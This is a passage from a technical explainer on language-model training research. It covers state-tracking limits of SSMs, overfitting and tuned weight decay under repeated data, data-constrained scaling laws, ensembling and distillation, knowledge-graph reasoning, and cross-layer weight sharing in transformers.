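| Start training at or near the hand-built weights | The usual starting weights were the obstacle | Training may be drifting away from the solution |
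| Train on short sequences first, then longer ones | Starting directly with long sequences was the obstacle | The result is inconclusive |

Only a proof can show that no choice of weights lets a model solve a task. A hand-built solution shows that the model can solve it only if the solution fits the real model, including its width and numerical precision. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that proving a solution can be constructed doesn't show that a model can learn it.

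Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, used all three tests on S3. Their model, AUSSM, has a state made of complex numbers, which each token can rotate by some angle. They proved that one layer can't solve S3 for sequences of every length, then built a two-layer solution by hand. The first layer makes a half turn for every swap, which tracks whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The second makes a third of a turn for every rotation, in a direction that depends on the first layer's state.

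They then trained two-layer models from random weights on sequences that grew from length 2 to 60. Even the best of three seeds, after a search over learning rates and state sizes, failed to reach 90% accuracy at length 100. When training started close to the hand-built weights, the model solved sequences at least four times as long as those in its training data. The architecture could represent a solution that worked on longer sequences, but training from random weights didn't find one.

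Adding a second layer also made AUSSM worse at tasks that need only one. On addition modulo 6, the one-layer model solved sequences of up to 940 elements, and the two-layer model only up to 100. On addition modulo 60, the one-layer model reached 240, and the two-layer model did not reach 100. All these lengths exceed the training length of 60, so the deeper models may have fitted the training data but generalised badly.

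Starting near a solution may help transformers less. Hahn and Rofin, cited by Shakerinava and colleagues, found that transformer solutions to some tasks of this kind are isolated points, so a small change to the weights ruins them.

Without such tests, researchers can easily mistake a training failure for a limit of the architecture. Nath, Khadilkar and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Transformers are Expressive, But Are They Expressive Enough for Regression?*, concluded that transformers are bad at approximating smooth functions, partly because a trained 15-layer model's output was closest to the correct answer only about 20% of the time. They didn't check whether hand-set weights would do better. Their theoretical argument has a similar gap because it relies on an earlier construction that needs an enormous number of layers. That construction shows only that so many layers are enough, and a different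 one might need far fewer.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) notes that transformers can easily express repeated function composition but often fail to learn it by gradient descent. Existing proofs of this difficulty typically show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn, and that function may not be the one an experimenter cares about.

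## Larger models trained repeatedly on limited data

Several models in the arithmetic and permutation experiments fitted their training data but failed on new problems. Language models can fail in the same way when trained repeatedly on a small collection of text. They lower the training loss partly by memorising details that don't recur in other texts, and a larger model can memorise more of them.

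Repeating training data is becoming harder to avoid. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. They therefore asked how to train the best model on a fixed amount of text when computation is unlimited.

### When 1.4 billion parameters did worse than 600 million

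Kim and colleagues trained Llama-style models of four sizes on 200 million tokens of web text. For each size, they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs, or full passes through the data, but left weight decay at the usual 0.1. Making the model about ten times larger lowered the validation loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

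The training losses point to overfitting. When all the models trained for four epochs, training loss fell with every increase in size, but validation loss still rose. The larger models fitted the training data better, so neither an optimisation failure nor a lack of expressiveness explains their poorer results on new text.

The gap between the two largest models was only about 0.02 nats, though. The loss of a 300-million-parameter model varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.008, so a gap this size could occasionally arise by chance. But the 600-million-parameter model also had a slightly lower loss with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

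But overfitting should matter less as the data grow, so the persistence of the gap suggests another cause as well. The larger model is twice as wide as the smaller one, at 2,048, but has 16 layers instead of 24. Kim and colleagues noticed this difference only after most of their experiments had finished, and they acknowledge that it may have contributed to the gap. The effect of stronger weight decay is better evidence that the larger model was overfitting.

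### Tuning weight decay for each size

At every training step, weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With η = 0.001, the usual λ of 0.1 shrinks a weight by 0.01% per step, and a λ of 3.2 shrinks it by 0.32%.

One epoch in these experiments took about 800 steps. At a constant learning rate of 0.001, a weight that received no further gradient would lose half its size in about 220 steps with λ = 3.2, roughly a quarter of an epoch. With λ = 0.1, it would take about 6,900 steps, more than eight epochs. Under strong decay, a model can therefore keep a pattern only if the data reinforce it often, as they do for patterns common to many texts. A quirk of one text is reinforced only once per epoch. This is a rough picture, because decay also changes how fast the network learns. In the experiments, strong decay slowed the fall in loss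 early on and made it much faster near the end.

Kim and colleagues tuned the decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. They changed one setting at a time until no single change improved the model.

| Parameters | Learning rate | Epochs | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

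The best decay for the two largest models was 32 times the usual value. With these settings, the loss fell at every increase in size, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model now did best. The fitted law for N billion parameters is

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

The law predicts a loss of about 3.51 for 600 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. Each doubling of the parameter count roughly halves the distance to 3.43, the predicted loss for an infinitely large model. In the Chinchilla scaling law, where the exponent is 0.34, a doubling removes only about a fifth of the excess loss due to limited model size. The best loss with the usual weight decay was 3.75.

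The limit of 3.43 is a rough estimate, because the law has three constants and the group fitted it to four models. Repeating the fit with other seeds moved the limit by up to 0.02. The steady improvement up to 1.4 billion parameters doesn't depend on the extrapolation. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had seven parameters for every distinct token, 140 times the ratio the Chinchilla rule of thumb recommends.

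When Kim and colleagues trained larger models with the weight decay that worked best for a 150-million-parameter model, the loss no longer fell with every increase in size. Reusing that model's number of epochs made the gains from size level off sooner. Using the same weight decay at every size can therefore make larger models look worse than they are, much as using the same learning rate can.

Strong decay has also helped in other experiments. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applied it to ordinary language models and to diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, using 100 million tokens of text. The two types reached similar losses, 3.42 and 3.48. With weak decay, the diffusion models were much less prone to overfitting than the ordinary ones, probably because random masking varies the task each time a text is repeated.

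Other ways of varying or restricting training can have a similar effect. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that smaller batches help on repeated data, probably because their noisier gradients reduce memorisation. Cutting the documents into new sequences in each epoch also helped. Looping, which reuses one block of layers several times, may also act as a regulariser.

### Why the loss can peak and then fall again

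Overfitting doesn't always get worse as a model grows. In double descent, test error usually peaks near the size at which the model can only just fit all its training data (the interpolation threshold), then falls as the model grows further.

Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose we fit n noisy data points with N coefficients. If N is much smaller than n, the model can't reproduce most of the noise. If N equals n, there is usually exactly one perfect fit, and it may need very large coefficients to pass through every noisy point. If N is much larger, there are many perfect fits, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest coefficients.

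The size of the coefficients depends on the singular values of the data matrix. The perfect fit divides the noise in each direction by that direction's singular value, so a little noise causes a large error when the singular value is tiny. For random data with N coefficients and n data points, the smallest singular value is about |√N − √n|. With 100 data points, it is about 5 for 25 coefficients, close to 0 for 100, and about 10 for 400. Noise therefore causes the largest errors when N is close to n.

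Weight decay removes this division by a tiny number. In linear regression, a penalty of strength λ on the squared coefficients multiplies the noise by s / (s² + λ) instead of 1/s. This greatly reduces the error in the directions with small s, which cause the peak. If s is 0.01 and the noise is 0.1, the error in the coefficients is 10 without the penalty and about 0.01 with λ = 0.1. A direction with s = 10 barely changes, because 10/100.1 is almost the same as 1/10.

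If λ is too small, part of the peak remains, and if it is too large, the penalty also suppresses useful patterns. Theorists have shown that for some regression problems, test error falls steadily with model size when λ is set to its best value for each size. Kim and colleagues say their results agree with this theory, although no such theorem covers transformers.

Transformers can show the peak too. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues trained German-to-English translation models of different widths on small datasets, and the test loss rose and then fell as the models got wider. With 18,000 sentence pairs instead of 4,000, the peak moved to wider models, because fitting more data requires a larger model. Some models of intermediate width therefore did worse with more data.

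Double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models scale. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) attributes this to common practices such as early stopping, which ends training before the validation loss has risen much. Repeating training data may bring double descent back in a different form. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeated data did the most harm within a particular range of repetition frequencies, and less above or below that range.

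With the usual weight decay, the 1.4-billion-parameter model could therefore have been on the way up to a peak, and a much larger one might have done better. Kim and colleagues did not train a larger model, so their results don't show whether this is true.

### A scaling law with a penalty for overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, turned the harm from repetition into a formula. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 epochs. Write N for the number of parameters, U for the number of distinct tokens and R for the number of epochs after the first. Their simplest law is

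loss = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, with repeated tokens counted as if they were new. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset were, and the next two terms shrink with more parameters and more tokens, respectively. The last term is the penalty for overfitting. It grows with the number of repetitions and the number of parameters per distinct token, and it is zero if the model trains on each text only once.

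An earlier law by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) treated repeated tokens as less and less useful, so it could not predict that another epoch would raise the loss. It explained 58% of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated data. The new law explained 95% with one additional constant, P.

Lovelace and colleagues fitted the law separately for each strength of weight decay. Going from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%.

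| Weight decay | Overfitting coefficient P | Loss floor E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

The drawback of strong decay is a higher loss floor. When the models trained on each text only once, a decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every budget. Changing the text had comparatively little effect on overfitting, with P differing by only 5% on a more heavily filtered educational dataset.

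Under the fitted constants, weight decay can change which model is best. For example, with 200 million distinct tokens, eight epochs (so R is 7) and a weight decay of 0.1, the penalty for a model with 250 million parameters is 0.0231 × 7 × 250/200, or 0.20 nats. Quadrupling the parameters lowers the size term by 0.22 nats but raises the penalty by 0.61 nats.

| Parameters | Predicted loss, weight decay 0.1 | Predicted loss, weight decay 1.0 |
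|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3.33 | 3.36 |
| 250 million | 3.27 | 3.22 |
| 500 million | 3.35 | 3.15 |
| 1 billion | 3.66 | 3.16 |

This formula predicts that the best size is about 245 million parameters with the weaker decay and 670 million with the stronger one. These predictions are approximate. A more flexible version of the law, with four constants, gives a penalty of 0.135 nats instead of 0.20 for the 250-million-parameter model. In that version, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the penalty by about 2.5, and doubling the number of extra epochs multiplies it by about 3.2.

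Since extra epochs raise the penalty faster than extra parameters do, the law often predicts that a larger model trained for fewer epochs will do better. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million distinct tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. A model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs reached a perplexity of 17.73, while one with 700 million parameters trained for ten epochs reached 20.44 (lower is better). A large model can therefore be a good choice for a small dataset if training stops early enough.

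Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models and more epochs. They took the constants of their basic law from experiments with different data processing and training code. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted those constants to Muennighoff's own single-epoch runs, the older law also implied that larger models and fewer epochs were better.

Further tests with 250 million distinct tokens show the interaction with weight decay. The law determined the model size and number of epochs for each budget and weight decay strength.

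| Weight decay | Arithmetic operations | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 700 million | 5 | 22.91 |
| 0.1 | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 3 billion | 2 | 23.13 |
| 1.0 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 550 million | 6 | 21.66 |
| 1.0 | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 1 billion | 6 | 20.34 |

With the usual decay, doubling the budget and using a much larger model did not help. With strong decay, the same change lowered the loss by about 0.06 nats. The small rise from 22.91 to 23.13 with the usual decay could be chance, but the loss differed by 0.13 nats between the two decays at the larger budget.

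All these models used the same learning rate, 0.0002, which may have contributed to the larger models' losses. Each fit also used one weight decay for all sizes, although the best weight decay rises with size. The largest model in the fits had about a billion parameters, so the law may not hold for much larger models.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) applies such a law to larger compute budgets. With 100 million distinct tokens, the law predicts that loss is lowest at 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations and rises with further computation. A developer could avoid the rise by stopping there, but would then gain nothing from a larger compute budget.

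Baron and colleagues searched for the best settings in 110 combinations of data, model size and epochs. They estimated that the best weight decay is proportional to

U^(−0.87) × N^0.40 × R^0.66

where R now counts all epochs, including the first. Doubling the model size raises the best decay by about 32%, and doubling the epochs raises it by 58%. Doubling the distinct tokens cuts it by 45%. In a test that took 16 times as much computation as the largest run used to fit the rule, the rule's settings did clearly better than fixed ones.

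### Several small models instead of one large one

Even with well-tuned weight decay, a single larger model may not be the best use of extra parameters. Kim and colleagues also trained ensembles, groups of models with the same architecture but different initial weights and data orders. To predict a token, they averaged the models' logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities.

Suppose there are two possible tokens, and two models give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. An ensemble that averages their logits gives it a probability of 0.75. The two models' losses are 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40, but the ensemble's loss is 0.29. Averaging logits can never give a higher loss than the average of the members' losses, because the loss is a convex function of the logits. The gain is larger when the members disagree.

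An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each, or 900 million in total, had a lower loss than 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The researchers estimated the loss for an ensemble of infinitely many models in the same way as for a single infinitely large model.

| What grows without limit | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Size of a single model | 3.43 |
| Number of 300-million-parameter models, each with the best settings for a single model | 3.34 |
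| Number of 300-million-parameter models, with settings chosen for a large ensemble | 3.27 |
| Both the number of models and their size | 3.17 |

Large ensembles worked well with twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay. Each member overfitted more, but averaging cancelled much of the damage. The members can still be too small, since the estimated limit for ensembles of 150-million-parameter models was worse than 3.43.

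These limits are extrapolations, and the lowest one depends on two successive fits. But in measured results, an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models reached a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size.

Kim and colleagues then trained a single new model with 300 million parameters on the original data mixed with text that this ensemble's members had generated. The model reached a loss of 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's advantage, even though the group had collected no more text. A model of this size could therefore represent a much better solution than ordinary training had found.

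Even a single teacher helped. A 300-million-parameter model trained with half the usual tuned weight decay had a loss of 3.71. A student of the same size, trained on the teacher's output and the original text, reached 3.43. A student trained only on the teacher's output did worse than the teacher, at 4.07.

One explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from Allen-Zhu and Li, is that different features of the data can each support a correct prediction. A single model tends to learn one of them and then gains little from learning the others. Independently trained models learn different features, so together they use more of them. In an early experiment, ten models trained jointly as one system beat a single model by only 0.02 nats. This fits the explanation, because the joint system had as many parameters as an ensemble but its parts did not learn independently.

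Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, worked out which part of the error averaging removes. They studied simple regression models that combine fixed random features, and measured the squared error. Let S be a single model's average squared error, and let C be the average product of two different models' errors on the same input. The squared error of an ensemble with K members is then

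C + (S − C) / K

If S is 1.0 and C is 0.6, an ensemble of four members has an error of 0.7, and adding more members cannot bring it below 0.6. C contains the errors that all the models share, including those caused by the limited data.

In the noise-free case at the interpolation threshold, Yang and colleagues found that S grows roughly as the square root of training time, while C stays bounded. The growing part of the error therefore comes from differences between models, which averaging reduces. This is why larger ensembles can benefit from longer training, although in some versions of the problem the best training time stays bounded.

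Language models trained on 10 million to 100 million tokens showed a similar pattern. At a fixed model size, validation loss was lowest after about 9 to 14 epochs, and larger models reached their lowest loss sooner. Averaging four models reduced the rise in loss after that point. With 100 million tokens and the same computation, the four models together had a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model twice as wide.

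Baron and colleagues combined ensembles with their rules for weight decay and learning rate. The earlier approach, which used the same settings at every model size, reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations. The new approach reached 3.27 at that budget and less than 3.20 with ten times as much computation. Adding parameters kept lowering the loss when some of them went into separate models.

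### Inferring missing facts from a knowledge graph

Overfitting can also affect how well a model infers new facts from its training data. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on knowledge graphs, which are collections of triples. Each triple has a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Washington DC, is the capital of, USA). They tested whether the models could infer triples missing from the training data. For example, if A is the father of B and B is the father of C, a model should be able to infer that A is the grandfather of C.

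One of the graphs, FB15K-237, comes from a real database and has 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 triples. The models had 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In each of 1,000 test questions, a model had to choose the correct tail entity from ten options without writing out any reasoning.

Training loss fell steadily with model size. Under long training, however, test loss fell and then rose as model size increased, and accuracy declined beyond a certain size. The pattern was clearest when Wang and colleagues replaced names with random numbers, so the models could not get hints from the words. As with web text, the larger models fitted the training data better but generalised worse.

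Wang and colleagues qualify this result. Larger models can match the best test loss if training stops early enough, and they do worse only when it goes on too long. The group therefore took each model's lowest test loss during training and defined the optimal size as that of the smallest model whose lowest loss is within a small tolerance of the best that any model can reach.

Suppose the best checkpoints of models with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 million parameters have losses of 2.40, 2.11, 2.01, 2.00 and 2.00. With a tolerance of 0.02, the optimal size is 5 million parameters. The two larger models are unnecessary, but they aren't worse. The group proved that as training gets longer, the optimal size measured this way settles at a fixed value, provided that all smaller models fall short by a clear margin.

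To predict the optimal size, they introduced graph search entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a random walk through the graph:

H = number of entities × (log₂ λ + h)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, which records which entities are connected. Its logarithm is the highest possible uncertainty, in bits per step, about which entity the walk visits next, and h is the uncertainty about which relation the walk follows.

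In a graph of 1,000 entities, each linked to four others, λ is 4, so each step has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the next entity. If two of the four links have one relation and two have another, the relation adds 1 bit. The graph search entropy is then 1,000 × (2 + 1) = 3,000 bits.

Wang and colleagues found that the optimal model size rose by about 124 parameters for each additional bit of graph entropy across their artificial graphs, or about 0.008 bits per parameter. If the example graph doubled to 2,000 entities with the same pattern of links, its entropy would rise by 3,000 bits and the optimal model size by about 372,000 parameters.

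The straight line explained 85% of the variation in optimal size and closely predicted the measured value for FB15K-237. More entities, relations and training triples all raised the optimal size, while the number of logical rules behind the graph had little effect. The group also proved that the optimal size should grow in proportion to the entropy, but only under strong assumptions, such as entity names that are random and carry no information.

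Earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, 250 times the figure for graph search entropy. But graph search entropy measures how hard the graph is to explore, and a model need not store that many bits to answer the questions. The difference therefore doesn't show that inference takes 250 times as many parameters as memorisation.

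The estimate also depends on the training procedure. In most of the experiments, Wang and colleagues compared models after 10,000 steps with a batch size of 1,024 triples. For a graph with 100,000 triples, that is about 100 epochs. They used the same learning rate for every model size and no weight decay. Tuned weight decay might flatten the right-hand side of the U, as it did on web text, but they did not test this. They also caution that the results don't apply directly to models trained on ordinary text.

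## Sharing one set of weights across all layers

A transformer can use the same weights in every layer, which is how the ALBERT team fixed BERT-xlarge. *Universal Transformers* (2018) had introduced this kind of weight sharing a year earlier and described it as a balance between expressiveness and inductive bias. Inductive bias is a model's tendency to learn one function instead of another when both fit the training data.

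Weight sharing can't make a 12-layer transformer more expressive, because an ordinary 12-layer model can compute the same function by storing the same weights in every layer. If the shared model still does better, either training failed to find good weights for the ordinary model, or it found weights that fit the training data but generalise worse.

### What sharing cost in ALBERT

*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared four kinds of sharing in a 12-layer model with a width of 768. It tested each kind with full-width token vectors and with vectors of 128 numbers, which another matrix expands to full width. The scores are averages over five language tests.

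| Shared weights | Parameters (128 numbers) | Score | Parameters (full width) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 million | 81.6 | 108 million | 82.3 |
| Attention only | 64 million | 81.7 | 83 million | 81.6 |
| Feed-forward only | 38 million | 80.2 | 57 million | 79.5 |
| All | 12 million | 80.1 | 31 million | 79.8 |

Sharing all the weights across layers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points with the smaller token vectors and 2.5 with the larger ones. Most of the loss came from sharing the feed-forward weights. This removes twice as many parameters as sharing the attention weights, but it reduced accuracy by more than twice as much. Lan and colleagues also found that sharing weights within small groups of layers worked better than sharing them within large groups.

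The parameters saved by sharing weights can be used to make the model wider. A 12-layer ALBERT model with a width of 4,096 had 235 million parameters, fewer than BERT-large, and its average score was 88.7, compared with 85.2 for BERT-large. It processed data about a third as fast, but still scored 1.5 points higher when both models trained for about the same number of hours.

Lan and colleagues describe weight sharing as a form of regularisation that stabilises training and helps generalisation. Their results give little sign that overfitting was a problem for these models. The largest ALBERT models still did not overfit after a million steps, and removing dropout, another regulariser, raised the average score from 90.4 to 90.7. Stability is the more plausible benefit, since token vectors changed more smoothly from layer to layer in ALBERT than in BERT.

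### Equal size and equal depth

Whether sharing seems to help depends on what the comparison holds fixed. In *ResidualTransformer*, Wang and Li (2023) trained speech-recognition models on 10,000 hours of English audio. Their standard model had 18 layers with separate weights and got 13.28% of words wrong. They compared it with smaller models, made either by removing layers or by keeping all 18 and sharing weights within groups of neighbouring layers.

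| Parameters in the layers | Fewer layers, separate weights | Word error rate | 18 layers, shared weights | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.9 million | 6 layers | 16.25% | Groups of 3 | 13.81% |
| 9.5 million | 3 layers | 20.11% | Groups of 6 | 14.59% |
| 6.3 million | 2 layers | 23.60% | Groups of 9 | 15.49% |
| 3.2 million | 1 layer | 33.23% | All 18 | 17.26% |

The shared models did much better than standard models with the same number of parameters, because they could apply more layers, but they all did worse than the standard model with the same number of layers. Wang and Li recovered much of the lost accuracy by giving each layer its own small correction to the shared weights, which reduced the error rate for groups of three from 13.81% to 13.52%.

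According to the same paper, earlier speech models with shared weights, trained on 100 to 1,000 hours of audio, matched or beat ordinary ones. A regulariser should help most when data are scarce, so these results fit the regularisation account, though the earlier models may have differed in other ways.

### Copying a list one element per layer

Sharing can also help a model with plenty of data if the test examples differ systematically from the training examples. Suppose an eight-layer model copies a list one element per layer. If the training lists have at most four elements, the first four layers learn to copy the next element. The last four layers never receive an uncopied element, so the training data don't determine what they would do with one.

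For simplicity, suppose each of the last four layers would either copy the element or do nothing. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models with the same training loss, only one of which can copy every list of up to eight elements. If all the layers share their weights, the rule "copy the next element, if there is one" applies in the last four layers as soon as the first four have learned it. The ordinary model can represent this solution too, but the other 15 fit its training data equally well.

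Sharing weights doesn't guarantee the right solution. The shared layer could instead learn to stop after four elements, which would fit the training lists equally well. Sharing would also hurt performance on a task that requires a different operation in each layer.

Transformers have difficulty with copying. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), an ordinary transformer failed completely to copy lists of lengths missing from its training data. The researchers improved its performance by learning new nonlinear functions for the model, using slightly longer lists than those used to train its weights. This did not fully solve the problem, but it shows that weight sharing is only one way to change a model's inductive bias.

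### Tasks built from repeated operations

Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, tested sharing on 12 tasks whose test examples are longer than the training examples or combine familiar parts in new ways. Six were algorithmic:

- adding two numbers
- adding numbers that may be negative
- reversing a list
- writing a list twice
- pairing every element of one list with every element of another
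- deciding whether two sets overlap

The other six came from published benchmarks. Two used SCAN, where the model turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and two used PCFG, where it applies a chain of operations to lists. The last two were COGS, where it turns English sentences into logical formulas, and CFQ, where it turns questions into database queries.

The models had two, four or six layers in both the encoder and the decoder. In the shared versions, all encoder layers used one set of weights and all decoder layers used another. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right. The table gives the average accuracy over the 12 tasks, where 1 is perfect.

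| Width | Layers in each stack | Separate weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 0.403 | 0.468 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.479 | 0.493 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.375 | 0.434 |
| 128 | 2 | 0.471 | 0.508 |
| 128 | 4 | 0.464 | 0.527 |
| 128 | 6 | 0.398 | 0.427 |

Sharing weights raised the average in all six cases, but some of the gains are unreliable. In the smallest model, more than half of the gain came from one task, writing a list twice, where accuracy rose from 0.283 to 0.750. The standard deviation between runs on that task was over 0.25 both with and without sharing.

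The PCFG results varied much less between runs. One PCFG test uses longer chains of operations than the training data, and the other uses new combinations. The six-layer shared model of width 128 scored 0.634 and 0.828 on these tests, compared with 0.50 and 0.72 for a much larger transformer in earlier work. The same six-layer model without sharing, which is a fairer comparison, scored 0.530 and 0.750.

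Ontañón and colleagues suggest that sharing suits tasks that repeat the same basic operations, such as copying or reversing. Their PCFG results fit this hypothesis, since sharing helped every model with four or six layers on both tests but hurt both two-layer models, which had little opportunity to reuse a layer. On COGS, which is less clearly built from repeated operations, sharing lowered accuracy in four of the six models.

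Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) explain in *The Devil is in the Detail* how giving each layer its own weights could hurt generalisation. An ordinary transformer tends to learn successive operations in successive layers. If "reverse" always comes before "copy" in the training examples, the early layers may learn only to reverse and the later ones only to copy, so the model fails when the order changes. With shared weights, any operation the model has learned is available at every layer.

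Training settings also affected the results. With or without sharing, the six-layer models did worse on average than the four-layer models of the same width. Ontañón and colleagues found that a lower learning rate improved the larger models and kept them from collapsing on the task of writing a list twice, which points to an optimisation failure rather than the overfitting they first suspected. All the models used Post-Norm and the same learning-rate schedule, so some of the advantage of sharing could come from easier training.

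Longer training reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Csordás and colleagues trained larger six-layer models on PCFG for about 237 epochs, compared with 20 in Ontañón and colleagues' study. Their model with separate weights scored 0.65 on longer chains and 0.87 on new combinations, slightly above Ontañón and colleagues' best model with shared weights. But sharing weights raised the scores to 0.78 and 0.93. Csordás and colleagues' scores are averages over five seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.03.

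### Larger gradients and faster training

*Understanding Parameter Sharing in Transformers* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attributes most of the benefit of sharing to faster training. If four layers share a weight, its gradient is the sum of the four layers' contributions. When these have the same sign, the sum can be several times as large as the gradient from a single layer. Lin and colleagues found that validation loss fell faster in models with shared weights than in ordinary ones under the same learning-rate schedule.

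They then tried to give an ordinary English-to-German translation model the same advantage by doubling its learning rate, warm-up and batch size. The ordinary model had six encoder layers, while the shared model had 24 with the same number of parameters.

| Encoder | Usual settings (BLEU) | Tuned settings (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, separate weights | 27.56 | 28.62 |
| 24 layers, shared weights | 28.27 | 28.69 |

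Tuning cut the gap between the shared and ordinary models from 0.71 to 0.07 BLEU, although the ordinary model used only about half as much computation per sentence. The shared model gained less from tuning, and its loss exploded under the new settings without a penalty on large weights. We would expect both results if sharing had already acted like a higher learning rate.

Gradient size may not be the direct cause, however, because the group trained with Adam, which largely corrects for it. A simpler possibility is that each training step changes 24 encoder layers in the shared model but only six in the ordinary one. If the changes add up, one step could move the encoder's output up to four times as far.

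These results provide little evidence about inductive bias. The translation test sentences resemble the training sentences, so the model doesn't need to recombine operations the way PCFG requires. The two encoders also differ in depth, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of sharing weights.

Some of their smaller models can be compared at equal depth. With six encoder and six decoder layers and the usual settings, the model with six sets of weights in each stack had a BLEU score of 27.56. The score fell to 26.03 with three sets, each used twice, and to 16.20 with one set used six times. Using that one layer once in each stack gave 21.42, so applying it six times made the model much worse. Lin and colleagues did not tune the shared versions of these small models, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from poor settings.

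Sharing can also slow training, as *Train Large, Then Compress* (Li, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) found for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, whether the sharing covered whole layers or only attention. On a limited compute budget, the shared models also ended up less accurate. Sharing all layers saved 41% of the memory at a batch size of 32, but Li and colleagues advise against it when computation is the main limit.

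The results probably differ because each group held different things fixed. Li and colleagues found that training speed depended mainly on the number of parameters. Sharing weights without adding layers removes parameters, so each training step achieves less while needing almost as much computation. In their main comparison, Lin and colleagues instead used sharing to add layers without reducing the number of parameters.

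### Separating a better bias from easier training

To find out why sharing helps on a task, we should compare models of the same depth and width with and without shared weights, tune each one separately, and measure accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of examples.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The shared model reaches a lower training loss | An optimisation failure in the ordinary model, which could have copied the shared one |
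| Both models fit the training data equally well, but the shared one does better on new kinds of examples | A better inductive bias |
| Tuning or longer training removes the shared model's advantage | Easier training with the original settings |

Csordás and colleagues' SCAN experiment comes close to this design. They used three-layer models that encoded the distances between tokens instead of their absolute positions. The models solved all held-out examples of familiar lengths, with or without shared weights. When the training outputs had at most 26 tokens, the model with shared weights solved all longer examples, while the ordinary one averaged 72%. Since both had learned the training task, the difference seems to come from inductive bias.

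The advantage appeared only in a narrow range of token limits, though. Both models mostly failed with a limit of 24 tokens or fewer and nearly always succeeded with 27 or more. Sharing also did not help models that encoded absolute positions.

The same paper contains evidence that sharing makes training easier. Ordinary models with distance encodings sometimes collapsed to zero accuracy on PCFG and never recovered, and sharing usually prevented this. Stopping training too early can also make an ordinary model appear to have a poor inductive bias. On COGS, the original researchers stopped training when performance on familiar examples stopped improving, and reported 35% accuracy on new kinds of examples. Csordás and colleagues ran the same code without early stopping and got 65%.

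The two explanations can also overlap, because an architecture affects which solutions training finds. Gong, Liu and Teng (2025), in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, conjecture that reusing a layer changes the shape of the loss surface, so that the model keeps improving after it has learned the simple patterns. In their small experiment, a model that used one layer three times improved on difficult sequences from 44.65% to 54.72% late in training, while a model that used one layer once stopped improving early. But the first model is also three times as deep, so isolating the effect of sharing would require comparing it with a model that has three separate layers.

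Yang, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Speeding up Deep Model Training by Sharing Weights and Then Unsharing*, kept the final architecture the same and shared weights only at the start of training. They illustrated the idea with a linear regression that had 200 weights and only 120 training examples, so infinitely many solutions fit perfectly. The true weights came from a normal distribution with mean one and variance one. They trained one model's weights separately for all 500 steps and kept the other's equal for the first 100. Both models fit the training data perfectly, but the second generalised much better.

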